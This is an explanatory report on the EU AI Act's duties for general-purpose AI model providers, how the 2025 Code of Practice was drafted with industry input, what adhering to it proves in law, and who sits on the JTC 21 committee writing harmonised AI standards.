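# Industry influence on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the legal weight of following it

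## The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models and the making of the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary rulebook for companies that make large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It sets out how such a company can meet its duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, around a thousand companies, associations, researchers and campaign groups had the chance to comment on it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The companies that owe the duties also met the drafters, sent in comments, lobbied over the content and, once the text was final, decided whether to sign it.

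### What the Act requires

The Act distinguishes between a model and a product built on it. ChatGPT is an AI system, and underneath it is a general-purpose AI model, which the Act defines as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and fit for building into many other products. The European AI Office's rule of thumb, given in its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), is that a model qualifies if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data from other parts. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping until somebody puts them on the market.

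A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market, for money or free of charge. The Act applies wherever the provider is based, so it covers both OpenAI in San Francisco and Mistral in Paris. A business that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 53 lists four duties for every provider. The provider must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give separate documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own products, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for detecting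 and honouring rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties but must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

That exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. These are risks of harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through everything built on the models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may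 reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

Providers of these models have four further duties under Article 55:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
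- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect both the model and the hardware it sits on with an "adequate level" of cybersecurity.

The duties have not changed since 2024. The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act for the first time on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to either list of duties or to the 10^25 threshold.

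### Why there is a code

The provisions are short given how much they demand. Article 55 sets out the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in a single sentence, without listing the risks, setting a test that a model must pass or specifying a level of risk at which a provider must hold a model back. The copyright duty leaves a similar gap, and *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, uses it to show how much the details matter. Article 53 obliges providers to respect a rightsholder's opt-out but does not settle what an opt-out looks like on a web page. Many sites rely on robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone but was not designed for reserving copyright. Rightsholders complain that it gives them too few options, but they have not agreed on a replacement. AI companies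 would prefer measures that leave them more freedom. Somebody has to decide which signals a company must obey, and that decision will strongly affect what the duty costs and what it achieves.

The Act assigns this work to codes of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office must "encourage and facilitate" codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the types of systemic risk and the measures for managing them. A provider can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but this is weaker than the presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards (technical standards that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request). A provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. If no code was finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate,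 the Commission could write binding common rules itself.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained none of this. General-purpose models became a pressing subject for legislators only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to extend the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to "general purpose AI systems" once the Commission had adopted a further legal act to do so. The European Parliament wanted statutory requirements for "foundation models", a term then used for much the same thing, along with regular dialogue between the AI Office and the companies that made them. Neither institution proposed codes of practice.

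The idea appears to go back to France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023, while negotiators were working on the final text, the three governments agreed on a non-paper, an informal document that sets out a position without formally committing anyone to it. Its central demand was "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters story published by Inquirer Technology. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), which drew on its own copy of the non-paper, reported that the governments opposed any statutory regulation of these models and did not want to introduce untested norms.

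The following month, negotiators reached a political deal that included codes of practice. They did so in a trilogue, the closed talks between Parliament, Council and Commission that settle most EU laws. No public record of those talks exists, so the link to the non-paper is an inference from timing and wording, though a fairly strong one. If the inference is right, the three governments got codes of practice, but not in place of statutory duties as they had wanted. The Act imposes those duties, backed by fines, and uses the Code to add detail to them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign is still bound by Articles 53 and 55.

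### Who made it

The AI Office, which the Commission set up as part of itself in January 2024, ran the whole process of drawing up the Code. It wrote the consultation questions, designed the drafting rounds, checked who was eligible to take part, picked the drafters and gave them legal advice. It also supervises providers, so it was organising the text against which it would later judge them. Article 56 names the level of detail in the training-data summary as a matter for codes of practice, but the AI Office produced the template for that summary in-house. Every provider must fill in the template, whether or not it signs the Code.

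The AI Board consists of one representative per member state and advises the Commission on the Act. It played little part in drafting the Code, probably because it was still getting organised when the work began. Its formal role came at the end, when the Board and the AI Office had to assess whether the Code adequately covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Since the AI Omnibus, the Commission now makes that assessment, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, according to the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduce.

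The AI Office chose 13 independent experts from volunteers to serve, unpaid, as chairs of the drafting process (formally chairs and vice-chairs). Most came from computer science or AI governance research, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. More than half worked at institutions outside the EU, among them Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and universities in Montréal and Ottawa. Their main task, as the AI Office described it, was to "synthesise submissions" from the participants and moderate the discussions. In practice they wrote the text, and no vote or consensus rule bound them to the participants' wishes, so they could adopt measures that many participants rejected. This is an unusual way to make European rules, and Article 56 mentions independent experts only in passing, among the groups that may "support the process". The chairs also signed a confidentiality declaration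 and may not disclose details of the drafting before 10 July 2030 without written approval from the AI Office, so outsiders must piece together much of the story from drafts, minutes and press reports.

Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, academia, other industry and downstream companies "may support" it. The AI Office called providers the "main addressees" of the Code and for that reason gave them separate workshops with the chairs. Everyone else worked through an online plenary divided into four working groups: one on transparency and copyright, and three on the assessment, mitigation and internal governance of systemic risk. Article 56 gives the European Parliament no role, but the chairs and the AI Office consulted its members during each round.

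### From the call to the final text

The AI Office opened a call for participants and a public consultation on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, about nine months later. The consultation received 427 submissions before closing on 18 September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

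The first draft, published on 14 November 2024, was 36 pages long. The chairs based it on the consultation and a first workshop with providers, so the companies had met the drafters before there was a text to discuss. The second draft followed five weeks later, on 19 December, and had grown to 66 pages of commitments, measures and performance indicators. In a box in that draft, the AI Office pointed out that the Act already defines systemic risk and suggested that the chairs' thoughts on the subject might fit better in the Office's own guidelines.

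The third draft was due in mid-February and came out on 11 March 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It contained 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to models with systemic risk. Written comments were open until 30 March, and meetings and further feedback continued after that. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, almost ten weeks after the 2 May deadline. No new public draft appeared in the four months between the third draft and the final text, so the changes made in that period are the hardest to trace to anyone in particular.

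On 1 August 2025 the AI Office and the Board published their finding that the Code was adequate, and the duties began to apply the next day. Under the schedule in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for new models since 2 August 2026 and will be able to do so for models already on the market from 2 August 2027.

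The final Code has 40 measures in three chapters, each with its own authors. The Transparency chapter gives all providers a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires. The Copyright chapter sets out five measures for meeting the duty to have a copyright policy, including a commitment to use crawlers that obey robots.txt and to respect other suitable machine-readable opt-outs. The Safety and Security chapter, by far the most demanding, describes how the few providers of models with systemic risk should assess, reduce and report those risks under Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents the three chapters as parts of one code, though the Commission has accepted a signature on a single chapter.

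People close to the process described the Code very differently in reactions collected in Andrews's July 2025 report, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, recommended it to companies with the words "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs". Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, said that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for not upholding the Code. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, objected that the text was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act. These accounts do not strictly contradict one another, because a company can win concessions and still dislike the outcome. But they leave open the main question of whether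 the companies bound by the duties shaped the text used to show whether they meet them.

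## What following the Code proves in law

The importance of industry's influence on the Code depends partly on what companies gain by following it. Some accounts overstate the legal gain. A provider that carries out every measure in the Code has good evidence that it meets its duties under the Act, but the Commission can examine the same conduct and still find a breach. Only a harmonised standard would give the provider stronger protection, and none exists yet for general-purpose models.

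### Three ways to show compliance

Article 53(4) sets out the options for the duties that every provider owes. Article 55(2) repeats these options in nearly the same words for the extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk.

If a provider shows that it complies with a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it meets the duties the standard covers, unless somebody shows otherwise. The Act grants this presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". If a standard covered cybersecurity but not incident reporting, a provider that met it would still need another way to show that it reports incidents properly.

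A provider can also rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance". The provider offers its adherence as evidence, and the Commission decides how much weight to give it. Neither article obliges the Commission to conclude that a provider following the Code meets its duties. This option lasts only "until a harmonised standard is published". The Act does not specify what happens if a standard covers only some duties. Presumably providers could keep using the Code for the rest, because otherwise a narrow standard would leave them worse off than before.

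A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". It can choose its own methods but has to persuade the Commission that they are good enough. The European Commission (2025) set out its expectations in its guidelines on general-purpose models, issued eight days after the Code. The provider must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the Code.

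Under that suggestion, even a provider with no intention of signing had a reason to care about the Code's wording. A company that refuses to sign may still have to compare its practices with the Code and explain each difference. A company could also adopt every measure without signing and present the result as its own alternative means, with no gaps to explain.

A company can be in several of these positions at once, because each applies to a particular duty. It might follow a future standard on cybersecurity, use the Code for its copyright policy and rely on its own methods for technical documentation. The Code does not cover the training-data summary, and Articles 53(4) and 55(2) do not apply to the duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk.

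### Evidence, but not proof

A co-chair who drafted the copyright rules also reads the Act to mean that adherence to the Code is never conclusive and that the Commission must judge compliance case by case, much as regulators do with codes of conduct under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, the law firm Crowell & Moring likewise advised that adherence is not conclusive evidence and that the Code "does not provide legal certainty". Recital 117, in the Act's preamble, calls codes a "central" tool for compliance, but that describes how much the legislators expected companies to use them and doesn't affect how much adherence proves.

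In recital 41 of the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Parliament and the Council wrote that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and does not lay down rules, but this one agrees with the wording of Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which grant the presumption only for compliance with harmonised standards.

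Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission* states that providers that choose not to adhere "will have to prove" that they comply, which could suggest that signatories don't have to. Signatories must also demonstrate compliance, but the Code gives them a ready-made way to do it. The European Commission has encouraged this misreading by promising signatories "more legal certainty" than companies that use other methods, on its own page about the Code. The comparison is probably right, since a company that invents its own methods knows even less about what the Commission will accept, but it doesn't guarantee that signatories will be found compliant.

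The difference between following the Code and meeting a harmonised standard could matter in a copyright dispute. Under the Copyright chapter, signatories commit to obey robots.txt and other suitable opt-out signals that either have been adopted by standards bodies or are state of the art and widely used by rightsholders. A provider's crawler might obey all of these but ignore a publisher's newer signal that no standards body has adopted and few other rightsholders use. If a harmonised standard covered opt-outs and the provider met it, the Commission would have to show that the provider had still broken its copyright duty. If the provider had followed only the Code, it could cite this in its defence, but the Commission could weigh that against all the other evidence. The Commission might decide that Article 53, which requires providers to identify opt-outs "including through state-of-the-art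 technologies", required more than the Code did.

Article 101, however, allows the Commission to fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules "intentionally or negligently", whichever way the provider chose to show compliance. Following the Code may help most here, because a provider that did everything in a text the Commission had judged adequate could argue with some force that it was not negligent. The argument is untested, and it would protect the provider only from a fine. The Commission could still ask the provider to make changes in order to comply, or to withdraw a model, under Article 93, which does not mention fault.

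If the Commission found that a provider had breached the Act despite fully following the Code, it would also have to explain why measures it had endorsed in general were not enough in that case. It could do so, particularly if the technology had changed or the provider had carried out a measure badly. But the Commission would find this uncomfortable, and in practice that discomfort may protect signatories more than the wording of Article 53(4) does.

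### When a code counts as approved

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider must show alternative means of compliance unless it meets a standard or adheres to an "approved code of practice". Following a code therefore has little legal effect until someone approves it, and the Act as passed in 2024 did not make clear who that should be.

The original Article 56(6) contained two procedures. In one, the AI Office and the Board assessed a code's adequacy. In the other, the Commission could "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union" by implementing act, a type of binding decision that goes through a committee of member-state representatives. Only the second procedure used the verb "approve", which suggests that a code had no effect under Article 53(4) until the Commission had adopted an implementing act. The Commission appeared to take this view in an FAQ on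 the Code, which described general validity as what made adherence a means of demonstrating compliance.

The argument for the adequacy assessment is that Article 56 seems to borrow from the GDPR's scheme for codes of conduct. Under that scheme, a supervisory authority approves a code, and the Commission may then separately give it general validity. It also makes sense for a light procedure to have only a modest legal effect, with greater effects requiring a heavier procedure.

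The European Commission adopted this interpretation in its July 2025 guidelines, telling providers that they could demonstrate compliance through a code that the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate. Before the decision, the law firm Jones Day (2025) expected the two bodies to approve the Code "via an adequacy decision". Another firm, Baker McKenzie (2025), reported afterwards that the Commission had confirmed its "formal approval" on 1 August.

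The Commission endorsed the text of the Code that day. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that the Commission found the Code met the requirements of Article 56(6) and contributed to the proper application of the Act. The Commission noted that the Board would issue its own assessment and that the Code remained open to monitoring, evaluation and adaptation. An assessment of this kind establishes that the Code's measures address the right duties, but not whether a particular company, such as OpenAI or Mistral, has carried out those measures or done so well enough.

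#### The change made by the AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus kept the adequacy assessment, now the Commission's task, but removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity (new Article 56(6), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Parliament and the Council explained in recital 41 that the Commission should have powers to impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and that approving a code was not strictly necessary because it has so little legal effect.

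They did not update the rest of the Act to match. The marked-up text from Osborne Clarke shows that Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, as does Article 89, under which the AI Office monitors whether providers adhere to one. But the only provision that described how to approve a code no longer exists. If approval still meant an implementing act, no code could ever qualify and providers could not rely on one. "Approved" is therefore best read as now meaning "assessed as adequate". Recital 41 supports this reading by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes with a positive assessment. The recital cites Article 54(2), which concerns the representatives that foreign companies must appoint in the EU, but it evidently means Article 55(2).

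The dispute probably made little practical difference while it lasted, because the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus took effect.

The loss of general validity may matter more. The Act never defined the term, but on the co-chair's reading it would have made the Code the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, for signatories and everyone else. Without the power to grant general validity, the Commission cannot apply the Code as it stands to a company that refused to sign. This removes one of the risks of staying out for companies that dislike the Code. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines still mention the power and are out of date on this point.

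Member states also lost some formal influence. The Board used to share responsibility for the adequacy assessment but now gives an opinion on it. The implementing act and the committee vote on approval have both been removed.

Article 56(9) still gives the Commission the power to write common rules. The Code is finished, so the Commission can no longer act on the ground that no code exists. But it could arguably act if it later found the Code or a subsequent version inadequate, because that ground has no deadline. Article 56(9) still refers to an assessment by the AI Office, although the new Article 56(6) gives that task to the Commission. The mismatch is harmless because the Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission. Unlike the Code, common rules would bind every provider, and member states would vote on them in committee.

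### What the Commission promises signatories

If following the Code is only evidence, a company might wonder why it should sign. Much of the answer lies in how the Commission says it will use its discretion. In the July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission offered signatories several advantages:

- It will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, so a signatory knows in advance what the AI Office will look at.
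- They can expect fewer demands for information and for access to their models. The guidelines make this promise indirectly, by warning that companies outside the Code may receive more of both throughout a model's life, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply.
- It may treat commitments that a provider has carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine.
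- They will enjoy "increased trust from the Commission and other stakeholders", on the grounds that they are open about the measures they take.

In its Q&A on the Code, the European Commission made a further concession for the first year. If signatories did not carry out all their commitments immediately, the AI Office would assume good faith and would not reproach them for violating the Act. The Commission had no power to take enforcement action during that year in any case.

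Only the point about fines has a basis in the Act itself. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments made in codes of practice into account when it sets a fine. Under the guidelines, it "may" do so, depending on the circumstances, and only for commitments the provider has implemented. Neither text guarantees a reduction or states how large one should be. The other advantages are statements of policy in the guidelines, which the Commission can amend or withdraw when it reviews them.

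The promise to focus on adherence comes closest in practice to a presumption. If the AI Office checks only whether signatories follow the Code, those that do will rarely have to defend themselves against the broader wording of the Act. But the AI Office can lawfully change its focus at any time, whereas a presumption would bind it. Under Article 89, companies that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act, even if the provider signed the Code.

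Signing also has a drawback for providers, because it gives the AI Office a detailed list of commitments to check. Those commitments do not become new legal duties. The Commission states in its Q&A that the Code "does not impose obligations", and Article 101 does not list breaking the Code as a ground for a fine. A signatory that skips a measure loses its evidence on that point and may attract an investigation, but the Commission would still have to find a breach of the Act itself.

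#### Signing one chapter at a time

A provider can sign only part of the Code, but under the Commission's guidelines, one that opts out of a chapter loses the easier route to demonstrating compliance "in that respect". A company that signs only the Safety and Security chapter, as xAI did, can use the Code as evidence of compliance with Article 55 but must show by other means that it meets its documentation and copyright duties.

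The legal basis for signing only some chapters is weaker than the Commission's practice suggests. Article 56(7) allows providers of models without systemic risk to limit themselves to the duties in Article 53, which in practice means signing the Transparency and Copyright chapters. It has no equivalent provision for providers of the most capable models that accept only the safety commitments. Selective signing would be easier to justify if the three chapters were separate codes, but the Commission has always treated them as one. A court challenge is unlikely because the companies that could sign benefit from the flexibility.

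Smaller providers can also sign more of the Code than they need to. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on signing that a company with no plans for a model with systemic risk may still sign the Safety and Security chapter if it specifies which of its models the commitments cover. The FAQ gives no deadline for signing, so a provider that did not sign in 2025 can still do so.

### Three companies facing the same allegation

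Three hypothetical providers each had a worldwide turnover of €40 billion in the previous financial year. Each has released a model with systemic risk, and the Commission suspects that none properly assessed whether its model could help criminals break into computer networks. That failure would breach the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Company A has signed the Safety and Security chapter, Company B has signed nothing, and Company C follows a hypothetical harmonised standard that covers risk assessment.

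| | What the company must show | What the Commission can do with it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, signatory | That it carried out the Code's measures on risk assessment | Treat this as evidence, but still find that the assessment fell short of Article 55 | €1.2 billion |
| B, non-signatory | What its own methods were, and why they were adequate | Judge the methods directly, with the Code as a likely point of comparison | €1.2 billion |
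| C, follows a standard | That it met the standard, and that the standard covers this duty | Presume compliance unless there is proof to the contrary | €1.2 billion |

Company A would probably start with its Model Report, in which, according to Jones Day, a signatory must explain before release how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk. It could add the results of its adversarial testing. If the tests were thorough and the report was up to date, the AI Office might well close the case, but it would not have to. It could decide, for instance, that the testers had missed an obvious method of attack and that the assessment was inadequate even though the company had followed each step.

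Company B may have done exactly the same tests, but it has no agreed description of good practice to rely on. It must first argue that its approach was sound, and then that it applied the approach properly. If it cannot show that the approach was sound, it is in difficulty even before the Commission has shown that anything went wrong, because Article 55(2) obliges it to demonstrate adequate means.

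By contrast, once Company C has proved that it met the standard, the Commission must produce evidence that its risk assessment was nevertheless inadequate, or show that the standard did not cover the risk in question. If the evidence is evenly balanced, Company C should win.

The maximum fine is the same for all three companies. Article 101 sets it at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and 3% of €40 billion is €1.2 billion. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The actual fines could differ below the maximum. Suppose the Commission considered €400 million, or 1% of turnover, the right starting point for this breach. Company A could ask for less because of its commitments under the Code, and the Commission would have to consider the request. Company B has no such commitments to cite. Article 101 does not mention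 standards as a factor in setting fines, so Company C would have to argue from the general requirement that fines be proportionate, or claim that a company that met a recognised standard was not negligent.

Any provider of a model with systemic risk might avoid a fine altogether. Under Article 93, it can offer to take measures against the risk during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

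Company B does carry one additional risk. The same €1.2 billion ceiling applies to a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to its model for an evaluation. A company outside the Code can expect more of these requests, so it has more chances to mishandle one.

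## Harmonised standards and who writes them

Companies help to write harmonised standards, and a provider that meets one gains a presumption of conformity, which following the Code does not give. Replacing the Code with standards would therefore give the industry a stronger legal defence. Whether it would also give the industry more say over the text is harder to establish, because nobody has yet started on a standard for general-purpose models. The evidence on influence comes from the standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education, the workplace and the courts.

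### From request to presumption

The EU has relied on harmonised standards since 1985, when it began to confine product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. Regulation 1025/2012 now governs the procedure, which starts with a formal request from the Commission. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It left out ETSI, the third recognised European standards body. According to *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, this was reportedly because US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there. The Commission replaced its request with an amended one in 2025.

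CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. The national standards bodies nominate its experts, who draft in working groups and proceed by consensus, which roughly means that nobody keeps up a serious objection. Commission officials attend as observers and neither vote nor draft. Seven had that status in early 2026, five of them from the AI Office unit that oversees compliance with the Act. Once a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through the national bodies. Those bodies then vote on the final text.

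Next, the Commission assesses whether the standard satisfies the Act and the original request. It paid the consultancy EY to do this for some earlier standards, but EY also has staff on JTC 21, and the Commission is using its own experts for the AI standards. Their checklist, agreed with CEN and CENELEC, requires that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests be reproducible. In a trial in February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

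If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts only then, so adoption by CEN and CENELEC does not by itself give companies any legal protection. The two bodies adopted a standard on quality management, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

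Even after a standard has been cited, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that it does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Parliament therefore has a formal power over standards that it never had over the Code. Companies and campaign groups have no equivalent right. If CEN and CENELEC deliver a deficient standard, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", although in February 2026 it had no plans to do so for AI.

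Writing these standards takes time. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, found that experts often struggled to agree even on which standards the Act needed and what each should cover. The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional package of measures", with a new target of late 2026. They asked JTC 21 to hand six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the work.

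### No request for general-purpose models

Article 40 of the Act tells the Commission to request standards for all the high-risk requirements "without undue delay", but standards for the duties of general-purpose model providers in Articles 53 and 55 only "as applicable" (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). The Commission has used this discretion. Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported in November that it would test the Code in practice before requesting standards, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

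Three months later the European Commission described its requests for AI standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Both requests, from 2023 and 2025, concerned high-risk systems, and there has been no sign of a third. A third would probably also go to CEN and CENELEC, and JTC 21 or a similar committee would then draft the standards. JTC 21's membership is therefore relevant to general-purpose models, but only as a guide to who might write standards for them.

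### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants. Their code of conduct commits experts to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" without consent when they use information from meetings that is not in the official minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory got round this by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 on their profiles or whom other members had tagged in posts. With a few additions from conference biographies and similar pages, it identified 143 people:

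| Affiliation | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee. Nearly a quarter came from US firms, a few of which had several. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list, and Amazon had two. Huawei, the only Chinese company, had four.

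The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. It also relies on what people said about themselves online, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every membership. Consultants and corporate specialists may be overrepresented because they have more reason than trade union officials or civil servants to advertise their expertise on LinkedIn, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership.

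In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. But a year later it cited to the Ombudsman a questionnaire, launched within JTC 21 in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no response rate, and the results are on a platform that outsiders cannot access.

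The membership may have changed between the two counts, but both could also be right for the same membership. Corporate Europe Observatory reaches a 55% majority only by adding the consultants to the company staff. If seven of those 24 consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, the industry share would drop to 71 out of 143, just under half. Consultants don't have to disclose their clients, so an outsider can't tell whether "industry" or "independent" is the fairer label.

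CEN and CENELEC did not give Corporate Europe Observatory the list it asked for. They have come closest to answering its criticism in a statement attached to the Commission's reply. In it, they defend the process by citing the public enquiry and efforts that went "beyond what was customary for other standards", including a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. They also confirm that working documents should stay within the participating bodies, but they do not address who the members work for.

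#### Numbers and influence

Experts draft the text of a standard but national standards bodies vote on it, so a headcount of experts is a poor measure of who decides. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several of those bodies. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries voice much the same opinion and then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation must present the position agreed in its own country, but industry also had a majority on the national committees whose membership is public, with 30 of the 52 seats in the Netherlands and more than half in France and the UK.

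Few of these people do much of the writing. An officer on one national committee said that at most five actually write standards. This favours companies that can pay someone to do it full time, but it also means that a determined outsider can have a real effect. Davenport, the convenor of one of the working groups, appealed for more input in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* and told readers to ask their national body to nominate them. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management. It and three other organisations, which represent consumers, workers and the environment, have a right to take part but no vote. The EU gives the four a total of about €4.2 million a year to take part in work on standards of all kinds.

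A dispute over quality management is the best evidence of what corporate participation achieves. According to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart, large US technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the European one. ISO/IEC 42001 covers risks to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so under the ISO approach a company could have weighed harm to people against its own lost profit.

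The experts agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it wherever the Act required, and the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the purpose. But the companies' preferred text was still the starting point, and the argument delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected the delay was deliberate but offered no proof. The episode suggests that large companies can shape the agenda and slow the work, but can still lose on substance when the law is clear and the Commission is paying attention.

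The law is often unclear. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the standards bodies' role under the Act, describes a dilemma that some commentators see when legislators leave questions of value open. Standards bodies can settle such questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or they can seek a consensus that may not exist among groups with conflicting interests. Article 55 sets no acceptable level of systemic risk, so anyone writing a standard for it would face this dilemma.

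### Private drafting and public law

The question of legitimacy became more pressing in 2016, when the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law even though private bodies write them. The case, *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), concerned building materials. The Court also held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and check the final drafts. This control by a public authority allows a privately written text to have public legal effects.

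Two organisations that campaign for open access to law asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, which the standards bodies normally sell. In March 2024, the Court ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P) that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, since people must be able to read the law. The ruling concerned finished standards, and the Commission argues that it doesn't extend to drafts, minutes or lists of participants, which have no legal effect. The Commission also argues that it must refuse to release preparatory documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

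Corporate Europe Observatory relied on both judgments when it complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and make the minutes public. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, says the Commission had earlier stated that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She wrote that she found this hard to reconcile with the case law.

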